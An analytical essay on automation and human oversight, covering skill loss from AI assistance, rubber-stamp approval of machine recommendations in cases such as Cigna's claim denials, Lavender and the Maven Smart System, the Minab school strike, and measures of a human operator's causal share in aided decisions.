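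Contractor and Reyes even found that access to AI improved unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts. But in trials with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found that participants performed worse and gave up more often once they no longer had AI. According to Fan, the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions. People chose how to use the AI in both studies, and those who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway. Bastani and colleagues' comparison of hints with solutions is stronger evidence because they assigned the type of help at random.

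Trainee endoscopists seem to have benefited from AI in another study from Poland. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. The AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other group. The AI-trained group also took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, although the records lacked this time for 38% of patients.

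Trainees using this AI still did most of the work themselves. They had to steer the camera, expose the bowel wall and decide what to do about each mark, so the marks may have worked more like hints than solutions. But each group had only three doctors, so one talented trainee could have produced much of the difference, however many patients the doctors examined. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while using AI but showed no significant lasting gain after they stopped.

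### Losing the ability to judge the machine

Bainbridge thought that some operators had been given "an impossible task" because they could not judge the machine's decisions even with their skills intact. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so the operator cannot check its work as it goes and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's view should prevail.

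That is too pessimistic when the operator has independent evidence. In the earlier target-finding example, an operator who judged 80% of each kind of object correctly cut the machine's mistakes from 100 to 72 by rejecting flags that looked wrong. But the benefit depends on the operator's skill.

Suppose that, after years of relying on the machine, the operator recognises only 60% of targets and mistakes 40% of other objects for them. If they go on rejecting flags as before, they miss 92 targets and act on 32 false alarms, for a total of 124 mistakes. More generally, if the operator recognises a share h of the targets and mistakes a share 1 − h of the other objects, the number of mistakes is

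(200 − 180h) + 80(1 − h) = 280 − 260h.

This exceeds 100 when h is below about 0.69. An operator whose skill has fallen that far would do better to accept every flag, because they can still change the outcome but make it worse on average.

Operators may not notice the decline, because their results with the machine still look good. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people systematically performed better on logic puzzles with AI than they later did without it. In the later unaided puzzles, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask, so the gap does not measure a loss of skill.

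People who let a machine do the work may also know too little about the result to check it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 participants who used AI for programming tasks with 26 who did not. The AI group finished one task in about half the time, but right after the session only 48% of them could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. Recall doesn't directly measure the ability to find bugs, but someone who remembers none of the code has to reread it before checking it.

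None of these studies tested whether people who lose a skill go on to approve more wrong output. They likely do, because wrong AI marks on brain scans misled inexperienced doctors more than experts. But the inexperienced doctors were beginners, not experts who were out of practice.

### When a skill can safely fade

Some skills that operators lose to automation are not worth keeping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this change "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study it answers. An endoscopist who spends less effort watching for polyps could spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing, degraded or misleading.

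The benefits may also outweigh the loss. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where AI increased detection whatever the endoscopist's skill. Suppose that AI adds 8.1 points to the detection rate when it is on, as in the randomised trials, and that doctors lose 6.0 points when it is off, as in Poland. If the AI is on for a share u of colonoscopies, the average change is

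8.1u − 6.0(1 − u),

which is positive if u is above about 43%. Both figures are uncertain. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to the letter, described their own study as hypothesis-generating. And if detection with AI is really lower than it was before doctors had AI, as the Polish figures suggest, no amount of use makes up for the loss.

An average gain in performance does not show that an operator's skill can safely fade, because the operator may need it most when the machine fails. The skill can fade safely if people will notice the failure and the backup does not require that skill. Bainbridge gives the example of a process that is simple and cheap to shut down, where the machine can do this automatically. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, the operator's skill would not help. Bainbridge argues that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build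 it if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

When doctors use AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies, their own skill at finding them matters more while the AI is running than when it breaks down. If the AI visibly breaks down, the clinic can postpone routine colonoscopies. But if it misses a polyp, no alarm sounds, and only the doctor's own search can catch the mistake. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilots, but these place very different demands on their users when they fail. Someone whose calculator breaks can use another one, while a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to keep flying.

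### What practice can restore

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. For pilots, the benefit depends on which tasks they do by hand. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Following the flight director's guidance probably does little to maintain instrument-scanning skill, and it gives no practice in navigation or diagnosis, which seem to fade faster.

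Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practise those skills more often, in flight or in training. They also suggest that pilots check the computer's work more actively, for example by comparing a new course with the chart. They question how much pilots can improve at this checking, because people find it hard to pay attention to a system that seldom fails.

Simulators let operators practise failures too rare or dangerous to meet at work. According to Bainbridge, a primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

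The study of 16 pilots gives some support to this. Seven said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines practise the same few familiar failures. The study was small and relied on the pilots' own accounts of their training, so it does not show that failure training is useless.

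Alternating between work with and without the machine would give operators regular unaided practice on real cases. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods with the AI switched off. The Polish clinics already did something similar, performing nearly half their colonoscopies without the AI after introducing it. If the AI did cause the drop in detection there, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. In the Japanese hospital, which also mixed aided and unaided work, unaided detection did not decline.

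Measuring unaided work can reveal a decline in skill. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. In a rough parallel from competitive programming, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a practice website from 2018 to 2025. It found that signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users who had qualified for elite contests. The paper suggests that qualification selects for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

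## Approving machine recommendations in large numbers

A skilled operator with good evidence still needs time to use it. When a machine produces recommendations faster than people can examine them, the time for each one depends on how many people share the work. The smallest number that can keep up is

reviewers needed = cases per hour × hours per review.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets in a day and a proper review of each takes 30 minutes. The reviews take 500 person-hours, which would require about 21 people working without pause for 24 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. More people are needed if the cases arrive in bursts or if two people have to check each target independently.

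Seven people on duty at a time cannot give every target a 30-minute review. They can keep to 30 minutes and let a queue build up to about 660 targets by the end of the day, cut each review to ten minutes, or review a third of the targets properly and approve the rest unread. The queue doesn't lower the quality of the reviews, but an organisation that bought the machine for its speed is unlikely to accept it.

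Both faster options leave 1,000 human approvals in the log, but which one catches more errors depends on how long the errors take to find. If 20 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and a 30-minute review catches 80% of wrong targets, reviewing a random third of the list would catch about five of the 20. Ten-minute reviews of the whole list do better only if they catch more than about 27% of the errors. They might well do so if the typical error is a mistyped coordinate, but they might catch almost nothing if it is a building that has changed its use, because finding that out means comparing old and new photographs or searching for the address.

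### Pressure to approve

A reviewer who refuses a recommendation usually pays for it at once. They have to explain the refusal, they hold up the work, and they may miss a quota. A reviewer who approves a bad recommendation pays only if somebody discovers the error and traces it back to them. Let r be the cost of refusing, b the cost of being blamed for a wrong approval, and q the chance that a wrong approval leads to blame. A reviewer who cared only about their own position would refuse when the probability p that the recommendation is wrong satisfies

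p > r / (q × b).

If being blamed is 100 times as bad for this reviewer as refusing, but only one wrong approval in ten leads to blame, the reviewer will approve any recommendation with less than a 10% chance of being wrong, which is far too lax a standard for a missile strike. Most reviewers also care about the people affected, so they will usually be more careful. But managers who set speed targets make refusing worse for the reviewer (raising r), and managers who keep investigations secret make blame less likely (lowering q). Both changes make approval more attractive.

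Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described a civilian case at the American health insurer Cigna in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, written for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. A program called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged claims that did not match. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

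At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Even the average overstates the attention each claim received, since a doctor who signs a whole batch at once has probably read none of the claims in it. Cigna answered that the program sped up payment for routine procedures and that nobody went without care, because the refusals came after the treatment. That affects how much harm the refusals did, but it does not make them medical reviews. In 2024 a Cigna doctor, Debby Day, told the same news organisations that her managers had pressed her to review cases too quickly and threatened to fire her.

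### Lavender

The Israeli army's use of software called Lavender in Gaza is a more disputed example. In April 2024 the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated how likely a person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point had marked about 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no female members.

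Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 person-hours, compared with 18,500 for half-hour reviews. The officers said an earlier check of several hundred cases had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking the target's sex would find the women among them but miss every man whom the software had confused with a militant, for instance because he had the same name as a militant or a phone that had once belonged to one.

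The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. An army can have that rule and still give analysts only 20 seconds to examine each target, so the denial contradicts the officers' account less than it seems to. The evidence on review times is weaker than in the Cigna case, because it comes from the recollections of anonymous officers rather than from company records.

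### The Maven Smart System

The United States has a system that covers more of the work. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI to military intelligence, which had far more drone video than analysts could watch. Its main product for people who plan strikes is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes how a strike passes through it:

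1. The system merges data from many sources on one map, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one, with a label. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels.
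3. A user selects a target. The software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user orders the strike in the same program and watches the result.

The machine therefore acquires and analyses most of the information and does part of the choosing, while the person confirms the label, picks the target and gives the order. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that before Maven, staff had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow and tedious, but it may also have given more people a chance to look at a target and question it.

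CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven matched the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Much of the saving came from the tedious work of gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who founded Project Maven, says that people used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it.

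But Cukor's figures do not account for the whole saving. If the software had removed only the data-gathering, and all of it, the analysis would still have needed 3 per cent of the 2,000 people, or 60. A cell of 20 can match them only if the software also does about two thirds of the analysis, or if people do less of it. The fraction is rough, because Cukor was speaking loosely and not about that cell in particular.

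CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the comparison it cites covers speed and staffing and includes no count of wrong targets. Military Times reports that in 2024 Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The models have probably improved a great deal since.

Language models have increased the speed further. CENTCOM's Maven has used Anthropic's Claude model to search documents, find patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS estimates that this gain is fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If a command used the combined gain entirely to produce more targets, it would need 50 times as many reviewers to spend as long on each target as before.

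The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

### The strike on the school in Minab

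On the first morning, a Saturday and a school day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. AP, which reconstructed the attack from interviews, video and satellite images, reports that the staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to fetch their children. One father took his 10-year-old son away and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. He had offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father. He later saw two burned bodies that he believes were theirs.

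Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, states that three missiles hit the compound and that the second struck a prayer room where the principal had gathered the children. AP could not establish how many hit the school itself. The counts of the dead also differ:

| Source of the count | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | More than 150 | About 120 |
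| Airwars, a group in London that records civilian casualties | 157 to 168 | 123 identified by name |
| Iranian state media, as AP reports them | 168 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports them | 182 | 168 |

Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports the UN figures. Airwars spent months matching names to the dead, so its lower figure is the most reliable minimum. The highest figure, which is for children alone, may be a mistake, since other reports give the same number for all the dead.

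### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that a wall separating the school from the base was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. Just Security reports that the watchtowers were also removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school had also had an online presence for years.

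In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes, but this made no difference. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst's digital tool had no link to the database from which the military draws its targets. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. An official told AP that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

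Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody corrected the entry. A letter to the defence secretary published by Senator Kaine's office says that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Each review probably made the entry look more reliable, but the reviews added no new evidence if the analysts used the same old information. According to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder, the images used for the strike were seven years old.

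CENTCOM planners then produced the coordinates using the classification supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Several further steps could have caught the error before the launch.

American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted them.

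Military lawyers also review targets. As Just Security points out, a lawyer who received the old classification would have had no reason to object to it. The same holds for an officer who gave final approval based on that classification.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials describe another check. Reviewers would look over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they noticed an anomaly, they could request a pixel-by-pixel computer comparison of satellite images. This saves work, but it reserves the best test for targets that already look suspicious. A reviewer who has only an old photograph of a naval base would see nothing odd in it and have no reason to request the comparison.

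According to sources cited in a CNN report of 7 July, the databases contained warnings to commanders that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was years old. Until then, it had seemed for some months that the people who approved the strike could not have known better. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* quotes the message that the targets "needed to be re-vetted", but senior commanders approved them anyway. Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes the decision to "expediency", as they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

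The warnings concerned the age of the information and did not identify the building as a school, but they were a good reason to look again. The commanders had the authority to wait for a newer picture. If CNN's sources are right, the approval was a real decision by commanders who knew their information was inadequate and went ahead because they were pressed for time.

Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. Based on the reported facts, the military followed that policy in Minab. Military Times reports that members of Congress asked a more useful question in March: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?"

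### Human error or too much reliance on AI

Officials who spoke to reporters in the first weeks blamed people and old data. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that the preliminary inquiry pointed to outdated intelligence, and The Washington Post (2026) reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources also said that the AI was not to blame. They said that the military mostly uses it to find unknown or moving targets, while the base in Minab was a fixed target from a list that analysts had compiled over decades.

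The Arms Control Association reports that critics have blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors in the war. Defense One argues that the school strike shows that Maven moves the process faster than people can validate its steps. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven may have reused the old classification without checking it and given it "a false aura of analytical confidence". It also reports that investigators were examining whether AI tools had passed on the error or failed to flag it, though officials thought this unlikely.

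Reporters disagree about what the AI did. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti writes that language models read and summarise documents, and considers them a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found too much reliance on AI as well as stale data.

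The evidence for human error is much stronger. The building changed years before anyone used Claude for targeting, an analyst recorded the change by hand, and people failed to move the record from one system to another. But this does not rule out that Maven contributed to what followed. Old entries do harm only when someone acts on them, and a system that lets a command strike 1,000 places in a day lets it act on many of them at once. Albergotti adds that an AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can compare images and search the internet. That may be true of an AI assigned to check the list. If anyone gave Maven that task in February, either it did not find the school or nobody acted on what it found.

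### What the number of strikes reveals about review

The number of strikes per day does not measure how long anyone spent on a target. Dividing the hours in the first day by the number of targets gives a minute and a half each, but much of the list existed long before the war. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 21 people working nonstop for a day, but one analyst could do it in about three months of ordinary working days. The 24 to 48 hours of review that Albergotti describes also came before the strikes.

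Results prepared early also go out of date. Suppose that one military building in 200 passes into civilian use each year. After a perfect review of 1,000 buildings, about five entries are wrong after one year and about 34 after seven. The actual rate is unknown and surely differs between a war zone and a quiet town, but the number of wrong entries grows with the time since the last real check, however careful that check was.

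Keeping such a list current takes relatively few people. Checking 13,000 targets, the number struck in the first 38 days, for half an hour each would take 6,500 hours a year, or three or four full-time analysts. The actual list must be longer, since it will include targets that the military never struck, and some sites need days of study. Even so, a staff shortage on the first day of the war cannot explain why an entry stayed wrong from 2019 to 2026.

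The military had meanwhile cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. According to current and former officials, the administration also lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one.

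Wes Bryant, who worked in another of these offices, told AP that the cuts had stopped the office's work on the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and places of worship, which everyone knew were out of date. A current no-strike list that included the school would have contradicted the target database, and someone would have had to decide which was right. Bryant and the other former officials have an interest in defending their programme, but it was one of the few sources of information about the building that did not depend on the old military classification.

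NPR reports that shortly after the war began, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also criticised "stupid rules of engagement" and said that they got in the way of winning. The strike on the school had already happened, so his remark could not have influenced the people who approved it. But it suggests that an officer who held up a target list to wait for new photographs could expect disapproval.

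### Investigations and legal findings

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, DIA analysts would normally review all the available intelligence to work out what happened, but CNN's sources said nobody had ordered that stage by early July. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, had replaced it. The general submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM held on to it. The official said the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers.

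CNN's sources also said that CENTCOM had allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned in interviews. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not use that information to avoid the same mistake. President Trump has said both that he does not think the United States carried out the strike and that a mistake based on old intelligence is possible.

The law of war requires an attacker to direct attacks only at military targets (the rule of distinction) and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (the rule of precaution). Just Security considers precaution the more directly relevant to the strike. Feasibility depends on the time and means available. A soldier under fire can check very little, but the school was a fixed building that any recent satellite photograph would have shown to be civilian, and the attacker chose the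 date of the strike. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data with the precaution rule in these conditions.

The building was not a military target, so the attack was unlawful on its face under the principle of distinction. The United States, however, accepts as a defence a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military. Whether the belief was reasonable depends on what the planners did to check it, which is a matter of precaution.

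According to Just Security, a war-crime prosecution was unlikely. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent, and nobody in the chain seems to have known that the building was a school. A more realistic charge would be dereliction of duty under American military law. A prosecutor would need to prove that a particular officer had a duty to verify the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and culpably failed to perform it.

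This analysis appeared four months before CNN reported the bypassed warnings. It makes an exception for commanders who had received a specific warning of the misclassification, but the reported warnings covered the age of many targets, not the status of this one. They would strengthen a case for dereliction more than a case for intent.

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, reached a harsher conclusion. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It concluded that the missile was aimed at the school, so the school was not hit by a stray missile or as a side effect of an attack on the base next door. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than criminal courts apply,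 and the report is not binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it.

The finding about the point of impact matters for preventing a repetition, because a more accurate missile would still have hit the school. The weapon and the people who fired it appear to have performed as intended, and the error was in the description of the target.

### Changes since the strike

CENTCOM has since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. CENTCOM has also added more public information of the kind that would have revealed the school, and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

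These changes address the fault in Minab directly, because a map or a business listing does not share the errors of a military database. However, Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. Resolving a flag in Maven may leave the old entry in place for the next person, much as the 2019 note did, unless someone also changes the entry by hand.

Flags also create work. If the software flagged 5% of 13,000 targets and each flag took an hour to resolve, the reviewers would need 650 hours. Commanders in a hurry could again go ahead without the reviewers. CNN's sources say that the old system already contained warnings, so a further warning is useful mainly if the strike cannot proceed until someone has dealt with it. The reported changes include no such block. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at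 a congressional hearing that month said human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

### Maven's first years in Somalia and Syria

*Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after American forces began using Maven's algorithms there in December 2017. It found no evidence that the algorithms had reduced civilian harm overall, which AI could do even if it failed to prevent some terrible mistakes.

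The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven supported, so the analysis can only compare time periods, not strikes with and without Maven. Other things also changed. In March 2017, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have raised civilian casualties regardless of Maven. The increase is therefore weak evidence that Maven caused harm. The lack of visible improvement is somewhat better evidence that it did not make strikes safer, though the looser rules could also have hidden a benefit.

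Official statements about individual strikes are rare. According to Airwars, the first concerned American strikes in Iraq. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said afterwards that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. Reports put civilian deaths at up to three, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. These accounts do not show whether an analyst checked the algorithms' work, or for how long.

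Shabibi describes a case from Syria in more detail. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was on it. Three farm workers were driving home about 300 metres away. Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

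The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge whether the people in it were a threat. He had to do this in the middle of a raid, and nobody on his side had been watching the vehicle. The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

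## Measuring how much the human contributes

A log of approvals records that a person took part in every decision, but not what they contributed. Assessing their contribution requires separate measures of how much they change the outcomes and whether those changes are improvements. An operator who often overrules the machine has a lot of influence on the outcomes but may be making them worse, and one who never overrules it may be right to accept its decisions.

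### The causal share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate the operator's causal share. It uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a choice, in bits. If an operator approves a proportion p of all cases, the entropy of their choice X is

H(X) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of the operator's decision is one bit if they approve half the cases. It is zero if they approve all or none, because anyone could then predict the decision.

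Part of the uncertainty disappears for someone who knows the machine's classification, Y. The part that remains is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y). To find it, one calculates the entropy separately for flagged and unflagged cases and takes the average, weighted by how common each kind is. The causal share is the fraction of the uncertainty that remains:

causal share = H(X|Y) / H(X).

The share is 0 when the machine's classification completely determines the operator's choice and 1 when the classification gives no information about that choice.

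Suppose that a machine flags 20% of cases. One operator nearly always follows it, and another departs from it more often.

| | Follows closely | Departs often |
|---|---|---|
| Approves flagged cases | 95% | 70% |
| Approves unflagged cases | 2% | 10% |
| Approves overall | 20.6% | 22% |
| Entropy of the choice | 0.734 bits | 0.760 bits |
| Entropy left when the classification is known | 0.170 bits | 0.551 bits |
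| Causal share | 0.23 | 0.73 |

For the first operator, the remaining entropy is 0.286 bits for flagged cases and 0.141 for unflagged ones, so the average is 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0.141 = 0.170 bits.

The first operator, with a share of 0.23, departs from the machine in only 2.6% of cases, and the second, with a share of 0.73, does so in 14%. The share is therefore not a percentage of decisions, though it is easy to misread as one.

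### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon that detects objects and classifies them as targets or non-targets, while an operator decides whether to attack. The operator's share depends mainly on how the machine's sensitivity compares with their own. The share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is about 40% to 60% when both are accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

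A human can contribute the same share in the loop as on the loop. In the model, the operator weighs the same information and reaches the same decision in both arrangements, and the only difference is whether they must press a button to attack or to prevent an attack. The model leaves out time, so it does not capture how the outcomes differ when the operator fails to decide in time.

It also assumes that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and weighs the possible mistakes as the machine's designers do. It assumes that the operator's observations are independent of the machine's, as they might be if one used a camera and the other a radar, and that conditions stay the same, so nobody learns or gets tired.

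Douer and Meyer themselves relaxed one of these assumptions. When the operator and the designers weigh mistakes very differently, the operator should trust the machine less, even if it is three times as sensitive. The operator's share then rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

### Calculated, measured and felt influence

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared real people with the rational operator by asking 60 students to act as quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller than intact ones. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. The researchers set the participants' sensitivity by changing how much the heights overlapped. Each participant judged 100 items with each of two machines, learned after every item whether they had been right, and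 then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Participant's d′ | Machine's d′ | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution | d′ of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 2.6 |

The calculation came within 13 percentage points of the measured share in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, weak inspectors worked with a good machine and had almost four times the influence they should have had. Their sensitivity with the machine was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better to follow the light every time.

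How much participants felt they contributed followed the same order as their measured share. Further analysis suggests that this feeling came mainly from how good they thought the machine was, and less from what they had actually contributed.

In a second experiment, 30 weak inspectors worked with two machines that were equally sensitive but had different thresholds. One machine flagged nearly all the defective items but also 65% of the intact ones, so an item with a red light had only about an even chance of being defective. With this machine, the participants' share was 85% and the combined sensitivity of participant and machine was 1.0, compared with 43% and 2.0 with the other machine. Designers could therefore raise an operator's share by making the machine's advice less useful, and a rule requiring a minimum share would give them an incentive to do so.

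### Testing the measure

An operator who decides every case by flipping a coin exercises no judgement, but has a causal share of 1, the highest possible, because the machine's output doesn't help predict how the coin will land. The measure can also understate an operator's influence. An operator who always does the reverse of what the machine recommends has a share of 0, although they change every outcome.

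The share can also be low for someone who ignores the machine. Suppose that 20% of cases are targets, and that the operator and the machine each classify 90% of targets and 90% of non-targets correctly, with unrelated errors. An operator who never looks at the machine's output then has a share of 0.77. If both accuracies rise to 99%, the share falls to 0.18, although switching the machine off would still not change any decisions. The machine's output predicts the operator's choices because both depend on the same facts. The formula therefore measures how much of the operator's behaviour the machine's output cannot predict, which is not quite the same as how much the operator causes. To separate the two, researchers can have people judge the same cases without the machine, or vary its advice at random.

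The share also depends on which cases are included. If a log contains only the targets that a machine recommended, the machine's classification is the same in every case and predicts nothing, so an officer who refuses one target in 1,000 has a share of 1. If the log covered everything the machine scanned, the same officer's share would be close to 0, provided they never added targets of their own.

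A low share may also be right. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied a dairy in Israel where the operator gets an alert that a milk container is empty and needs cleaning, then presses a button to fill it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full container as empty and the detergent ruins the milk, but 99.975% of alerts are correct.

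Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator believes the container is full, the alert has about a 99.8% chance of being right. Checking the container costs an average of 750 shekels in lost production, while ruined milk and detergent cost 5,040. The expected loss from trusting an alert the operator doubts is therefore about 0.225% of 5,040, or 11 shekels. The best policy is to obey every alert, which gives the operator a share of zero, although managers still held the operator responsible for a ruined batch.

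However, the 90% is an average, and some memories are much more reliable than others. A check would be worthwhile only if the operator had evidence about 600 times as likely when the container is full as when it is empty. Someone who filled the container half an hour ago, and knows that the milk usually lasts four hours, may have evidence that strong. The best operator would then override the alert on rare occasions, and their share would be slightly above zero.

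### Judging a single decision

The causal share is an average over many cases, so it cannot describe a single accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposed two measures for single events, one for the information behind the decision and one for the choice itself.

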